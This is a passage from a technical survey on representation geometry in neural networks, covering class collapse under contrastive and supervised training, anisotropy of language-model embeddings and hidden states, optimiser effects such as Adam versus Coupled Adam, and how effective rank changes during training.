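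*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the gap. If a class contains both fluffy and smooth dogs, a network can bring all the training photographs to one point by ignoring fluffiness, or by responding to fluffiness and using accidental details of each photograph to cancel the response. New photographs have different details, so the cancellation fails and the second network still tells fluffy dogs from smooth ones. For a linear model, Xue and colleagues prove that both kinds of solution minimise a supervised contrastive loss, and that the minimising solution with the smallest weights ignores subclass differences such as fluffiness.

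They conjecture that gradient descent drifts towards the simpler solution. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with only its 20 broad labels, a linear classifier's accuracy on the 100 narrow classes rose for about 200 epochs, then fell as the network lost much of what it had learned about the finer distinctions. Accuracy on the broad classes did not fall.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the difference within a class remains after training. They trained encoders on broad labels, froze them, and fitted a linear probe to predict the narrow classes. CIFAR-10 had two broad labels, animal and vehicle, and CIFAR-100 had its usual 20.

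| Training | CIFAR-10, narrow classes | CIFAR-100, narrow classes |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, no labels | 77.6% | 60.5% |
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8% | 56.1% |
| Supervised contrastive with repulsion inside classes | 77.1% | 58.7% |
| The same, with an autoencoder added | 79.1% | 65.0% |

The 51.8% is far above the 20% limit, so the test representations had not collapsed completely. Using two labels instead of none still lowered the score by 26 points. With 20 labels, the drop was only about four points. Chen and colleagues explain that collapse is easier when the classes are fewer and broader.

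Repulsion inside classes recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10, but spread alone does not guarantee useful distinctions. If an encoder is flexible enough, swapping the positions of any two dogs leaves the training loss unchanged, so fluffy and smooth dogs could end up thoroughly mixed. Matching altered copies of the same photograph helps keep similar dogs together, and removing the alterations lowered accuracy by 35.4 points. The autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, also helps by keeping details that the labels do not require.

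Hui and colleagues found a similar drawback when they retrained the whole network. They saved networks at different points of training on two broad classes, then fine-tuned them on the narrow ones. Networks that were more collapsed before fine-tuning performed worse after it. The saved networks also differed in how long they had trained, so collapse may not be the only cause.

Ordinary training often stops before neural collapse has gone far. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of it within the usual number of steps, for an image network on two datasets or for the language model BERT on two others. In a preliminary test on a small network, Hui and colleagues found that earlier layers collapsed less than the last one, and later in training, so a concept missing from the last layer may still be available for editing in an earlier one.

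*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that collapse appears even when the labels are random, so collapse does not show that the classes are meaningful.

Training without labels can also lose concepts, through what Xue and colleagues call feature suppression. A contrastive loss rewards any feature that distinguishes one image from another, even if the feature is unrelated to the image's content. When random bits were added to each image of a handwritten digit, the encoder could identify images by the bits, and accuracy on the digits was 61.2%. A combined loss, half supervised and half unsupervised, raised digit accuracy to 79.4%. In their linear model, an embedding with too few dimensions keeps the features with the most variance, and widening a real network on a similar version of CIFAR-10 raised subclass accuracy from 34.4% to 76.7%. The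 combined loss also helps against class collapse, raising narrow-class accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 from 26.1% to 41.4%.

### When merging is useful

Some differences within a class are not worth keeping. Laurent and colleagues built a vocabulary of 1,200 words, divided equally among three concepts, which we can think of as vegetables, dairy and meat. A category is a sequence of 15 concepts, and a sentence belongs to it if each word comes from the concept at the same position in the sequence. Their networks had to sort sentences into 1,000 such categories after seeing five examples of each.

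Although no individual word was labelled, the 1,200 word embeddings, each with 100 dimensions, settled almost exactly on three equally spaced vectors, one per concept. The networks then classified new sentences with 100% accuracy. Each category covers 400¹⁵ possible sentences, so memorising five of them helps little. Once "potato" and "leek" have the same embedding, whatever the network learns from one applies to the other.

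Merging was less complete when some words were much more common than others, as in real language. The embeddings of words from one concept still pointed the same way, but they were longer for common words than for rare ones, and accuracy on new sentences dropped to 45%. A normalising step called LayerNorm, which gives each embedding the same mean and spread across its coordinates, restored the merging and the 100% accuracy. Without LayerNorm, the network also reached 100% with 500 examples per category, so equal lengths mattered mainly when data was scarce.

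"Potato" and "leek" are interchangeable only for this task. Because these embeddings merge them, nobody could later remove "potato" and leave "leek" in place. Merging is a useful abstraction if no later use depends on the difference, but a training loss contains no information about later uses. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) argues more generally that training classifiers on labels severely reduces the information needed to segment, complete or generate images.

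### Categories that nobody labelled

Collapse within categories can happen without labels. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) trained a joint-embedding network on 57,903 scientific papers, each divided into aspects such as claims, methods and results. The network had to predict the representation of one hidden aspect from the others. As in BYOL, a slowly updated copy of the encoder supplied the target.

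The network did well on two standard checks. A linear probe identified a paper's field with 87.1% accuracy, and the effective rank was between 18 and 47 out of 128. But when Rabby and Auer used the network's predictions to find the missing aspect among those of all the papers, they did no better than chance, recovering 0.00 of about 14.4 bits. Averaging the untrained text embeddings of the visible aspects recovered 14.28 bits.

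The loss permits this failure because the error is zero if the target encoder gives every method the same vector and the predictor always outputs that vector when a method is missing. Plain matching has the same constant solution, except that here each aspect has its own constant vector. In the trained representations, differences between aspects accounted for 99.61% of the variance and differences between papers for 0.39%. In the input embeddings, differences between papers accounted for 86.05%, but that figure comes from a different text encoder than the one used in training.

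Effective rank is a poor guard against this, because it depends on the proportions of the eigenvalues, not their size. Even tiny differences between papers can produce a high rank if they point in many directions. The representations did still vary slightly within an aspect. You can't tell a text's field just from knowing that it is a method, so the probe must have used some of that small variance. The predictions had lost much more, with an effective rank of only 1.9.

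It is also unclear whether training erased the differences between papers or never built them up, since the effective rank was already at its final level before the first step. The choice of loss clearly mattered, because a redesigned objective recovered 14.36 bits, nearly all of them, but only 0.31 when its loss alone was changed back to regression. Adding ordinary negatives to the original set-up had not helped, because a network can separate methods from results without separating one method from another.

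### Do language models collapse?

A language model is also a classifier, whose input is the text so far and whose classes are the tokens that could come next. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four reasons not to expect full neural collapse in language models. There are far more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, training usually ends after a few passes over the data, and the same text can continue in several ways. For example, "Once upon a time" opens more than half of the sequences in TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, but a comma follows it only three times in four.

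Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on these stories and found that variation within classes shrank relative to the distances between classes as models grew and trained for longer. However, their measure depends on the scale of the representations. It divides a variance by the fourth power of a distance, so doubling every representation would reduce the measure to a quarter without changing the shape of the cloud. Abrahao traced a false scaling trend in an earlier version of his own work to a scale-dependent measure.

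Abrahao measured shares of variance, which do not depend on scale, in 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance at the next-to-last layer was among hidden states followed by the same token. In GPT-2 XL, the share was 69%. The share did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

Much of this variation may be necessary. After one text "tea" is far more likely than "coffee", and after another the reverse is true. If both texts had the same hidden state, the model would have to give the two words the same odds each time. For a category of two tokens, Abrahao proves that

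D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²,

where D is the average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean, q is the average probability of the first token, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' output weights. I is the information that the text provides about which of the two comes next. If the first token has a probability of 0.9 after half the texts and 0.1 after the rest, then I is about 0.37 and D must be at least 1.47/R². If the text provides no information, the bound is zero and the hidden states may merge.

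The result for larger categories is still a conjecture, and the bound is loose. In 286 pairs of tokens, the variance was typically 21 times the minimum set by the theorem. But the theorem does show why next-token training preserves differences that a classifier with a few fixed labels can discard.

Further training on a few labels can remove that protection. *CLSGen* (2026) reports that a language model fine-tuned only to classify had lost almost all its ability to write coherent text after the 11th epoch. This evidence comes from the model's output rather than the variance of its hidden states, so the cause could be neural collapse or ordinary forgetting.

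## Why do a language model's word embeddings drift into a narrow cone?

A language model learns one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it computes a hidden state h for the text so far and scores each token by the dot product of h with that token's embedding. The embeddings therefore do the same job as the class vectors of a classifier. In a classifier with ten balanced classes, training tends to space the class vectors evenly around the origin, but a language model's embeddings often end up on one side of it.

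*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) reports this drift in a transformer trained to translate English into German. Almost every pair of word embeddings had a positive cosine similarity, and a two-dimensional projection showed the embeddings bunched in a narrow cone. For comparison, the paper also plots the class vectors of a digit classifier and the word vectors of Word2Vec, an older method that learns from neighbouring words, and both sets surround the origin.

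The translation model used weight tying, which means that the same table of word vectors provides the first layer's input and is used to score the possible next words at the output.

### The push on rare words

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves its embedding by

η(1 − pᵢ)h if i is the correct token, and −ηpᵢh if it is not.

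Each training update moves the correct token's embedding towards the hidden state and all the other embeddings away from it. Common words are often correct, so their embeddings move in both directions, but a rare word is almost never correct, so nearly all its updates move it away. Most words are rare in this sense, and even "is" makes up only about 1% of the translation data.

The pushes would largely cancel if hidden states pointed in all directions equally. To find out when they don't, Gao and colleagues study a token that never occurs in the training text, and hold the rest of the network fixed. Apart from a constant, the loss is then the average over all hidden states hᵢ of

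log(exp(hᵢ·w) + Cᵢ),

where w is the unused token's embedding and Cᵢ is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the other tokens. The loss falls whenever hᵢ·w falls. Suppose some direction v has a negative dot product with every hidden state. Moving w further along v then always lowers the loss, and the best position for w is infinitely far away.

Gao and colleagues prove that such an escape direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the points, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

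Take three hidden states in the plane, (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1). The triangle between them lies entirely to the right of the origin, and v = (−1, 0) has dot products of −2, −1 and −1 with them. An unused token can escape to the left. Now replace the third hidden state with (−2, −2). The weights 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7 give

2/7 (2, 1) + 2/7 (1, 2) + 3/7 (−2, −2) = (0, 0),

so the triangle contains the origin. Taking the dot product of both sides with any v shows that the three products, weighted in this way, must add up to zero. They can't all be negative. Any direction that lowers the token's score for the first two hidden states raises it for the third, and the best position for w is at a finite distance.

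Does the condition hold in real networks? Gao and colleagues argue that LayerNorm almost guarantees it. LayerNorm first standardises a hidden state so that its coordinates sum to zero, then multiplies coordinate j by a learned scale gⱼ and adds a learned shift bⱼ. Every hidden state that comes out satisfies

Σ hⱼ/gⱼ = Σ bⱼ/gⱼ,

which puts all of them, and their convex hull, on one flat surface. This surface contains the origin only if the right-hand side is exactly zero, and training is unlikely to hit zero exactly. But the argument gives no guarantee of a strong push. If the right-hand side is merely close to zero, the escape direction it supplies may be nearly perpendicular to the hidden states. In a network that leaves out the shift, the right-hand side is zero and the argument no longer applies.

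Real rare words do occur now and then. Gao and colleagues split the loss for such a word into the text without it and the small share ε of text that contains it. The first part resembles the never-occurring case and is nearly the same for any two rare words. Suppose it curves upwards at a rate of at least α in every direction, while the second part stays between −B and B and curves downwards at a rate of at most β. If ε is small enough, the word's best embedding then lies within a squared distance of

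4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

from the best embedding for the first part alone. With α, β and B all equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, that is a distance of about 0.2. Two rare words therefore tend to end up near each other. The assumption about α needs outside help, though, because a loss with an escape direction has no finite minimum. A penalty on the length of the embeddings would supply the missing curvature.

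### Freezing the rare words

Yu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested whether rare words cause the cone. They trained a six-layer language model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and sorted the vocabulary into frequent (30%), medium (50%) and rare (20%) tokens. Early in training, the embeddings of rare tokens left the main cloud first, and the others followed.

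Yu and colleagues then repeated the training with the rare embeddings frozen at their starting values. To measure isotropy, they summed exp(w·a) over all embeddings w for each of several perpendicular directions a, and divided the smallest sum by the largest, so the best possible score is 1. Freezing raised the score from 0.293 to 0.739. Some of that rise is automatic, since a fifth of the embeddings kept their random starting values. But the frequent tokens' embeddings trained as usual, and their score still rose from 0.426 to 0.840. When the rare embeddings were unfrozen partway through training, the rare tokens' score fell steeply, and then the frequent tokens' score fell too.

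Freezing barely changed the model's overall perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between), which went from 20.77 to 20.78. But perplexity on rare tokens rose from 814 to 3,018, because the model could no longer learn where to place their embeddings.

A less drastic experiment divided the gradient of a rare token's embedding into three parts: the pull towards hidden states where that token is correct, the push away from hidden states where a common token is correct, and the push away from hidden states where another rare token is correct. Removing only the last part left the isotropy score at 0.317, close to its usual value. The push away from common tokens' hidden states was the damaging part, and rare-token perplexity was almost ten times as high with it as without it.

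Yu and colleagues turned this into a training method called adaptive gradient gating, which weakens that push for tokens that were rare in recent batches. In a larger model with the GPT-2 medium architecture, the method raised isotropy from 0.377 to 0.813 and cut rare-token perplexity from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The model also predicted 345 different rare tokens, up from 91.

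### Why Adam moves the whole table

The push on rare words leaves something unexplained. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, dispute that the embeddings occupy a narrow cone at all. In their account, every embedding except the correct token's moves in the same direction at each step, and the embeddings drift together. But the pushes and the pull on a given step always balance. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total movement is

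η(h − Σ pᵢh) = 0.

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is correct, a step of gradient descent moves their embeddings by 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 times ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the hidden state. These moves sum to zero, so the average embedding doesn't change. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that the output layer's gradients leave the average unchanged throughout training with plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, so rare words can drift one way only if common words drift the other way.

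Language models usually train with Adam instead. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares (the second moment), and moves the weight by about −ηm/√v. This gives weights with small or infrequent gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v for token embeddings and found it roughly proportional to how often the token occurs, so if one token is 100 times as common as another, Adam divides its steps by a number about ten times as large.

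The table below shows the effect on one common token and two rare ones, with a learning rate of 1. The gradients are measured along h, and a positive gradient moves an embedding away from h.

| Token | Average gradient m | √v | Plain step | Adam step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | −2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rare | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rare | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 0 | | 0 | −0.6 |

The gradients still cancel, but Adam shrinks the common token's pull more than the rare tokens' pushes, so the mean moves away from h. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) gives the exact change in each coordinate of the mean embedding, which is −η times the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the scaling factor (1/√v here) and m. If every token has the same scaling factor, the covariance is zero.

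Timing adds to the imbalance. When a rare token occurs, its large gradient immediately increases v, which weakens the gradient's own pull. During the long gap before the token occurs again, v decays, so the small pushes have a growing effect.

Kar also proves that RMSProp, Adafactor and Lion share the problem, while Shampoo and Muon, two methods that rescale whole matrices, keep the mean fixed. In a test with 512 classes, Shampoo and Muon moved the mean embedding by less than 10⁻¹⁵ over 300 steps, while the other three moved it by at least 0.36. Developers who train with Muon generally still use a version of Adam for the output layer, so they don't get this benefit.

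### Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose replacing each token's v in the embedding table with the average of v over the whole vocabulary. All embeddings then have the same scaling, and the output layer's updates sum to zero again. The rest of the network keeps ordinary Adam.

They tested Coupled Adam on models of 125, 355 and 760 million parameters, each trained on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens with three random seeds. They also trained models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, with one run per setting. All the models used weight tying. Each table cell gives the result for ordinary Adam, then Coupled Adam. Accuracy is an average over several standard language tests, and the last column is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of an embedding.

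| Parameters | Training tokens | Test loss | Accuracy | Relative offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 3.03, 2.97 | 34.6%, 35.0% | 0.82, 0.03 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 2.68, 2.65 | 38.5%, 39.2% | 0.73, 0.01 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2.433, 2.448 | 40.2%, 39.6% | 0.45, 0.03 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 2.257, 2.273 | 45.1%, 44.1% | 0.40, 0.06 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 2.278, 2.277 | 44.6%, 44.7% | 0.43, 0.09 |
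| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 2.131, 2.129 | 49.0%, 49.2% | 0.41, 0.14 |

Coupled Adam shrank the offset in every run, which is strong evidence that per-token scaling causes most of it. The effect on performance is less clear. The two larger models did worse with it at about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing. With four times as much data, their loss was 0.001 or 0.002 lower, but such a small difference between single runs is weak evidence of an improvement. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suggest that the larger models' bigger batches, and therefore fewer training steps, delayed the benefit.

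Some offset also remained, and it grew with model and data size. Weight tying is the suspected cause, because it means the embedding table also receives gradients from the input end of the network, and these gradients need not cancel. This explanation was not tested.

The most striking gains were in word similarity, which is measured by how well the cosine between two embeddings correlates with people's ratings of how alike the words are. For the smallest model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.57. Part of that gain may come from the measurement rather than from better-organised embeddings, because cosine is sensitive to an offset shared by all the embeddings. Spreading the embeddings evenly across directions also isn't enough for good predictions. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the embeddings by plain gradient descent, the isotropy score reached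 0.98, higher than the 0.83 for Coupled Adam, but the test loss was worse (3.00 against 2.97).

### A shared offset or lost dimensions?

These explanations predict different shapes. Adam's per-token scaling should give all words a shared offset, which one subtraction can remove. The push on rare words should separate them from common words and crowd them together. A lot of variance would then lie along a single direction related to frequency, and rare words would be harder to tell apart. Neither mechanism implies that the embedding table as a whole must lose dimensions.

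Gao and colleagues reported that a few singular values of their embedding table were much larger than the rest, which looks like a loss of dimensions. An offset can produce some of that pattern, because singular values reflect the mean unless someone subtracts it first. For example, the 125-million-parameter model trained with ordinary Adam had an offset of 0.82. Even if its embeddings all had the same length and were spread evenly around their mean in 768 dimensions, the largest singular value would be about 40 times the others.

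The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value was roughly 300. With Coupled Adam, it was still about 60, although an offset of 0.03 could account for a ratio of only about 1.3. The embedding table therefore has an uneven spread that the offset doesn't explain. The ratio compares only the two extremes, so it can't show how many dimensions are weak.

The isotropy score used by both Yu and colleagues and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk is poorly suited to settling the matter. If a centred table has a variance of 0.01 in one direction and 0.001 in another, the score is about 0.995. The score also depends on the length of the embeddings. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used larger steps for the embeddings in Coupled Adam, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.01, but the relative offset was still only 0.06 and the loss rose by only 0.01.

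Other training settings affect the number of dimensions in use. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger batches consistently raised effective rank and lower weight decay reduced it, but neither had a consistent effect on performance.

The evidence best supports the offset explanation, and the offset does less harm than Gao and colleagues feared. Adding the same vector u to every output embedding adds the same constant, u·h, to every score, and softmax cancels that constant. With separate input and output tables and no weight decay, the shift therefore leaves every prediction unchanged in exact arithmetic.

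However, computers round numbers, so large scores lose precision. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. At high rates, ordinary training produced large offsets and eventually diverged. Subtracting the mean embedding after every step prevented significant instability. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) also suggests that higher learning rates amplify the drift and, with it, the growth of the scores.

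Centring the embeddings does not remove the differences between rare and common tokens. In a small language model with known true probabilities, Kar found that Adam typically gave rare tokens about a fifteenth of the probability their frequency warranted. Averaging Adam's squared gradients over more steps removed nearly all of this bias, and Coupled Adam removed most of it. Kar expects the problem to affect only extremely rare tokens in pretraining with millions of tokens per batch.

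This complicates Fraser and Wielopolski's first claim, that training without a spreading term concentrates representations. Cross-entropy has no spreading term for the embeddings, since it compares each embedding only with hidden states. Yet the same loss produces a large offset with Adam and almost none with plain gradient descent. Adding a spreading term, such as Gao and colleagues' penalty on cosine similarity, can counteract the drift, but so can changing the optimiser.

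### Separate input and output tables

Many recent large models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2, use separate input and output embedding tables. The Qwen3 family ties them in models with up to 4 billion parameters and separates them in models with 8 billion or more. Output embeddings still drift when the tables are separate. Stollenwerk and colleagues saw large offsets in untied models too.

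Embeddings in the input table change direction less than those in the output table. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, tracked both tables of an untied model, OLMo-1B, through its first 20,000 training steps. By the end, the average cosine between an embedding and its starting value was 0.87 in the input table and 0.56 in the output table.

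In a tied model, the output end influences the shared table more than the input end does. Lopardo and colleagues found that it supplied about 70% of the gradient to the table during the first 1,000 steps. After the best linear alignment, the tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with an untied model's output table and 0.525 with its input table. The tied and untied models had trained on different versions of the data, which may account for part of the difference. In a more direct test, multiplying the input gradients by five raised the tied table's similarity to the untied input table only from 0.216 to 0.222.

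With weight tying, the output table's drift thus also affects the vectors that the first layer reads. Lopardo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Pythia, a family of untied models, is less anisotropic than tied models. But tying is probably not the only influence on the degree of anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent large models and found that the embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

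## Are a language model's hidden states concentrated too?

A token's embedding is the same in every text, but its hidden states depend on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". Most steering and projection methods act on hidden states, so the spread of those states matters more for editing than the spread of the embeddings.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* measured the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words from different sentences. In GPT-2, a transformer that predicts the next token, this average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. It was also well above 0 in the hidden layers of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words.

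Such a high baseline changes what a cosine means. A cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" means the model has almost ignored the context if random words average 0, but if random words average 0.99, the two occurrences are less alike than two unrelated words usually are. After a correction for the baseline, a single fixed vector per word explained on average less than 5% of the variance in that word's hidden states, so the states still varied a lot with context despite their high cosines.

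### A few very large coordinates

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so researchers can measure how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each term over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using four transformers with 768 coordinates per hidden state. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, another language model, one coordinate supplied more than 99%. They call these coordinates rogue dimensions.

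In XLNet's last layer, the largest coordinate averages 180. The other 767 average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Take two tokens that both have exactly 180 in the large coordinate, and let their other coordinates vary independently. The large coordinate adds 180² = 32,400 to the dot product, and all the others together add about 5. The squared length of each vector is about 32,400 + 460, so the cosine is

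(32,400 + 5) / (32,400 + 460) ≈ 0.99.

Without the large coordinate, it is 5/460 ≈ 0.01. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular in 767 dimensions and nearly parallel in 768.

Subtracting the average hidden state removes the coordinate's average of 180, but not its variation around that average. Two tokens' centred vectors have a cosine of about 0.47 if the coordinate is 20 above its average for both, and about −0.47 if it is 20 above for one and 20 below for the other. The average cosine over many pairs can therefore be 0 while one coordinate still determines which pairs look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. Dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation corrects for this, and it brought cosines closer to people's ratings of word similarity in almost every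 layer of all four models.

The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity can have little effect on a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dominant coordinates had almost no effect. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. The values of the dominant coordinates depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input.

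The large coordinates do matter for edits to earlier layers, though. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every transformer it examines, including two Llama 3 models, has a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times the median. Each transformer block first divides its input by a measure of the input's overall size, which a very large coordinate mostly determines. If a network divided the XLNet vector above by its root mean square, halving the large coordinate would almost double all the others. The zeroing experiment could not detect this effect because it removed coordinates after the division.

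### Does attention pull tokens together?

A transformer passes information between tokens through a step called attention. The model computes a query vector for each token and a key vector for each token it can draw on. Softmax turns the dot products of a query with the keys into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to average vectors computed from the tokens. Averages tend to lie closer together than the points that go into them, so many rounds of attention might bring a text's hidden states closer together.

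Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention Is Not All You Need* that attention layers stacked directly on top of one another do this extremely fast. A simplified case with two tokens shows why. Place them at (m, g/2) and (m, −g/2), so that they share the first coordinate and are a distance g apart, and let every query, key and value equal the token's own vector. Each token then scores itself higher than the other token by g²/2, and after averaging, the gap between them is

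g · tanh(g²/4),

which is about g³/4 for a small gap. A gap of 1 shrinks to 0.24, then 0.004, then 0.00000001. The closer the tokens get, the more evenly each one attends to both, so the next average removes even more of the difference. In the limit, all tokens in the text have the same vector. The matrix of their hidden states then has rank 1, and theorists call this rank collapse.

This proof leaves out two parts of real transformers. A skip connection adds each token's old vector to the output of attention, and an MLP, a small network, transforms each token separately. Dong and colleagues show that both counteract the collapse. In the two-token case, a skip connection makes the gap grow from 1 to 1.24 and then to 1.70, but it also doubles the shared coordinate m at every layer. If m starts at 1, the cosine between the tokens rises from 0.60 to 0.82 and then to 0.91, even though they are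 moving apart. Skip connections can therefore preserve the differences between tokens without keeping the average cosine low. In a trained network, the learned weights determine how fast the shared part grows.

In *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) keep the skip connection and treat depth as continuous time. In their model, tokens gather into clusters as depth goes to infinity. But the model has no MLPs and uses the same attention weights at every depth, whereas a real transformer has a few dozen layers and learns different weights for each.

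Both theories are about tokens within one text, while the average cosine compares words from different texts. If averaging within a text produced the cone, words from the same sentence should be much closer together than words from different sentences. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* found that they were no closer in GPT-2. They were closer in BERT, but generally less so in higher layers. Words in the same sentence grew more alike from layer to layer only in ELMo, which is a recurrent network without attention.

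Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, give a different argument that attention causes the concentration. All the character-based models they tested had a high average cosine in at least one layer, and those working purely with characters or bytes seemed to have even higher values. Models that read and write characters or bytes should largely escape the concentration if rare words alone caused it. Every layer of every speech transformer they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Image transformers varied, and two had low values in every layer. When they passed random inputs through an untrained transformer block, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs.

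They then followed a BERT model through training. In most attention heads (units that each compute their own queries and keys), the average query and the average key came to point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. Attention also became sharper, with more weight on a few tokens. Godey and colleagues suggest the drift makes sharp attention easier by increasing the size of the dot products.

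Part of that explanation does not work. If k̄ is the average key and dⱼ is the difference between key j and that average, the score of key j for a query q is

q·k̄ + q·dⱼ.

The first term is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it, just as it cancels a shift shared by all output embeddings. A shift in the keys therefore can't sharpen attention, but a shift in the queries can, because it changes q·dⱼ and pushes every query's attention toward the same keys. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlations, not causes.

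Concentration doesn't require attention either. ELMo, which doesn't use attention, had average cosines above 0 in its hidden layers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model that summarises the text so far in a running state instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same network's outputs over each sentence's tokens instead gave an average cosine of 0.453.

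### How effective rank changes during training

Measurements on finished models cannot show when concentration begins. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, computed effective rank at successive stages of training in two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. They used the last layer's hidden state for the final token of each text. The training loss fell steadily, but effective rank went down, up and down again:

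1. While the learning rate was still increasing, effective rank collapsed, and the models produced repetitive text.
2. It then grew two- to threefold. During this phase, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data.
3. Finally it fell, while accuracy on factual questions rose sharply.

The largest OLMo-2 model that Li and colleagues followed showed signs of further rises and falls in effective rank late in training. The intermediate layers went through the same phases. A falling effective rank therefore does not mean a model is getting worse, although Li and colleagues say their evidence is mostly correlational.

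A linear network with a softmax classifier reproduced all three phases. Common classes separated before rare ones. Each direction grew in proportion to its current strength, so new information went mainly into directions that were already strong. The final fall occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the network had fewer dimensions than classes, both of which are true of language models.

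The weak directions still mattered. Li and colleagues tested several models on science questions after deleting some directions from their hidden states. Pythia-1B normally scored 83.8%, and it scored 84.9% without the ten directions with the most variance. As with the rogue coordinates, the model could do without them. With only those ten directions, it scored 22.5%, about what guessing among four answers would give. OLMo-2-7B fell from 97.0% to 15.5% when only its top ten were kept.

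Training after pretraining changes effective rank again. In Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose during training on example answers and during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell during reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. They link the rise under DPO to its loss, which has the form of a contrastive loss with one negative. But DPO separates the probabilities of two answers, not their hidden states, so the similar form does not by itself explain the rise.

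Effective rank also depends on the input. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model that researchers trained further on time series, such as sensor readings. The model's effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25, and its predictions of text got worse. On time series, its effective rank fell only moderately on average and rose in the middle layers.

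In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue that training strengthens directions in which hidden states already vary. In ten models, they found the main directions of variation early in training and compared the gradients along them with those along an equal number of other directions. The gradients were typically several times stronger along the main directions, and often at least ten times stronger. The difference later shrank in many but not all of the models.

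Some of this difference is automatic, because the gradient of a linear layer's weights is a sum of products of error signals and inputs, so it can only be large in directions where the inputs are large. The result is consistent with a feedback loop that keeps strong directions strong, but it doesn't show what first made them strong.

### Which models, layers and measures?

In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) reported a clear exception to the cone. They found that the large Pythia models have nearly isotropic representations and traced this to the learned scaling factors in the final LayerNorm. In the XLNet example, a scaling factor of 0.01 on the large coordinate would reduce the cosine from 0.99 to about 0.02.

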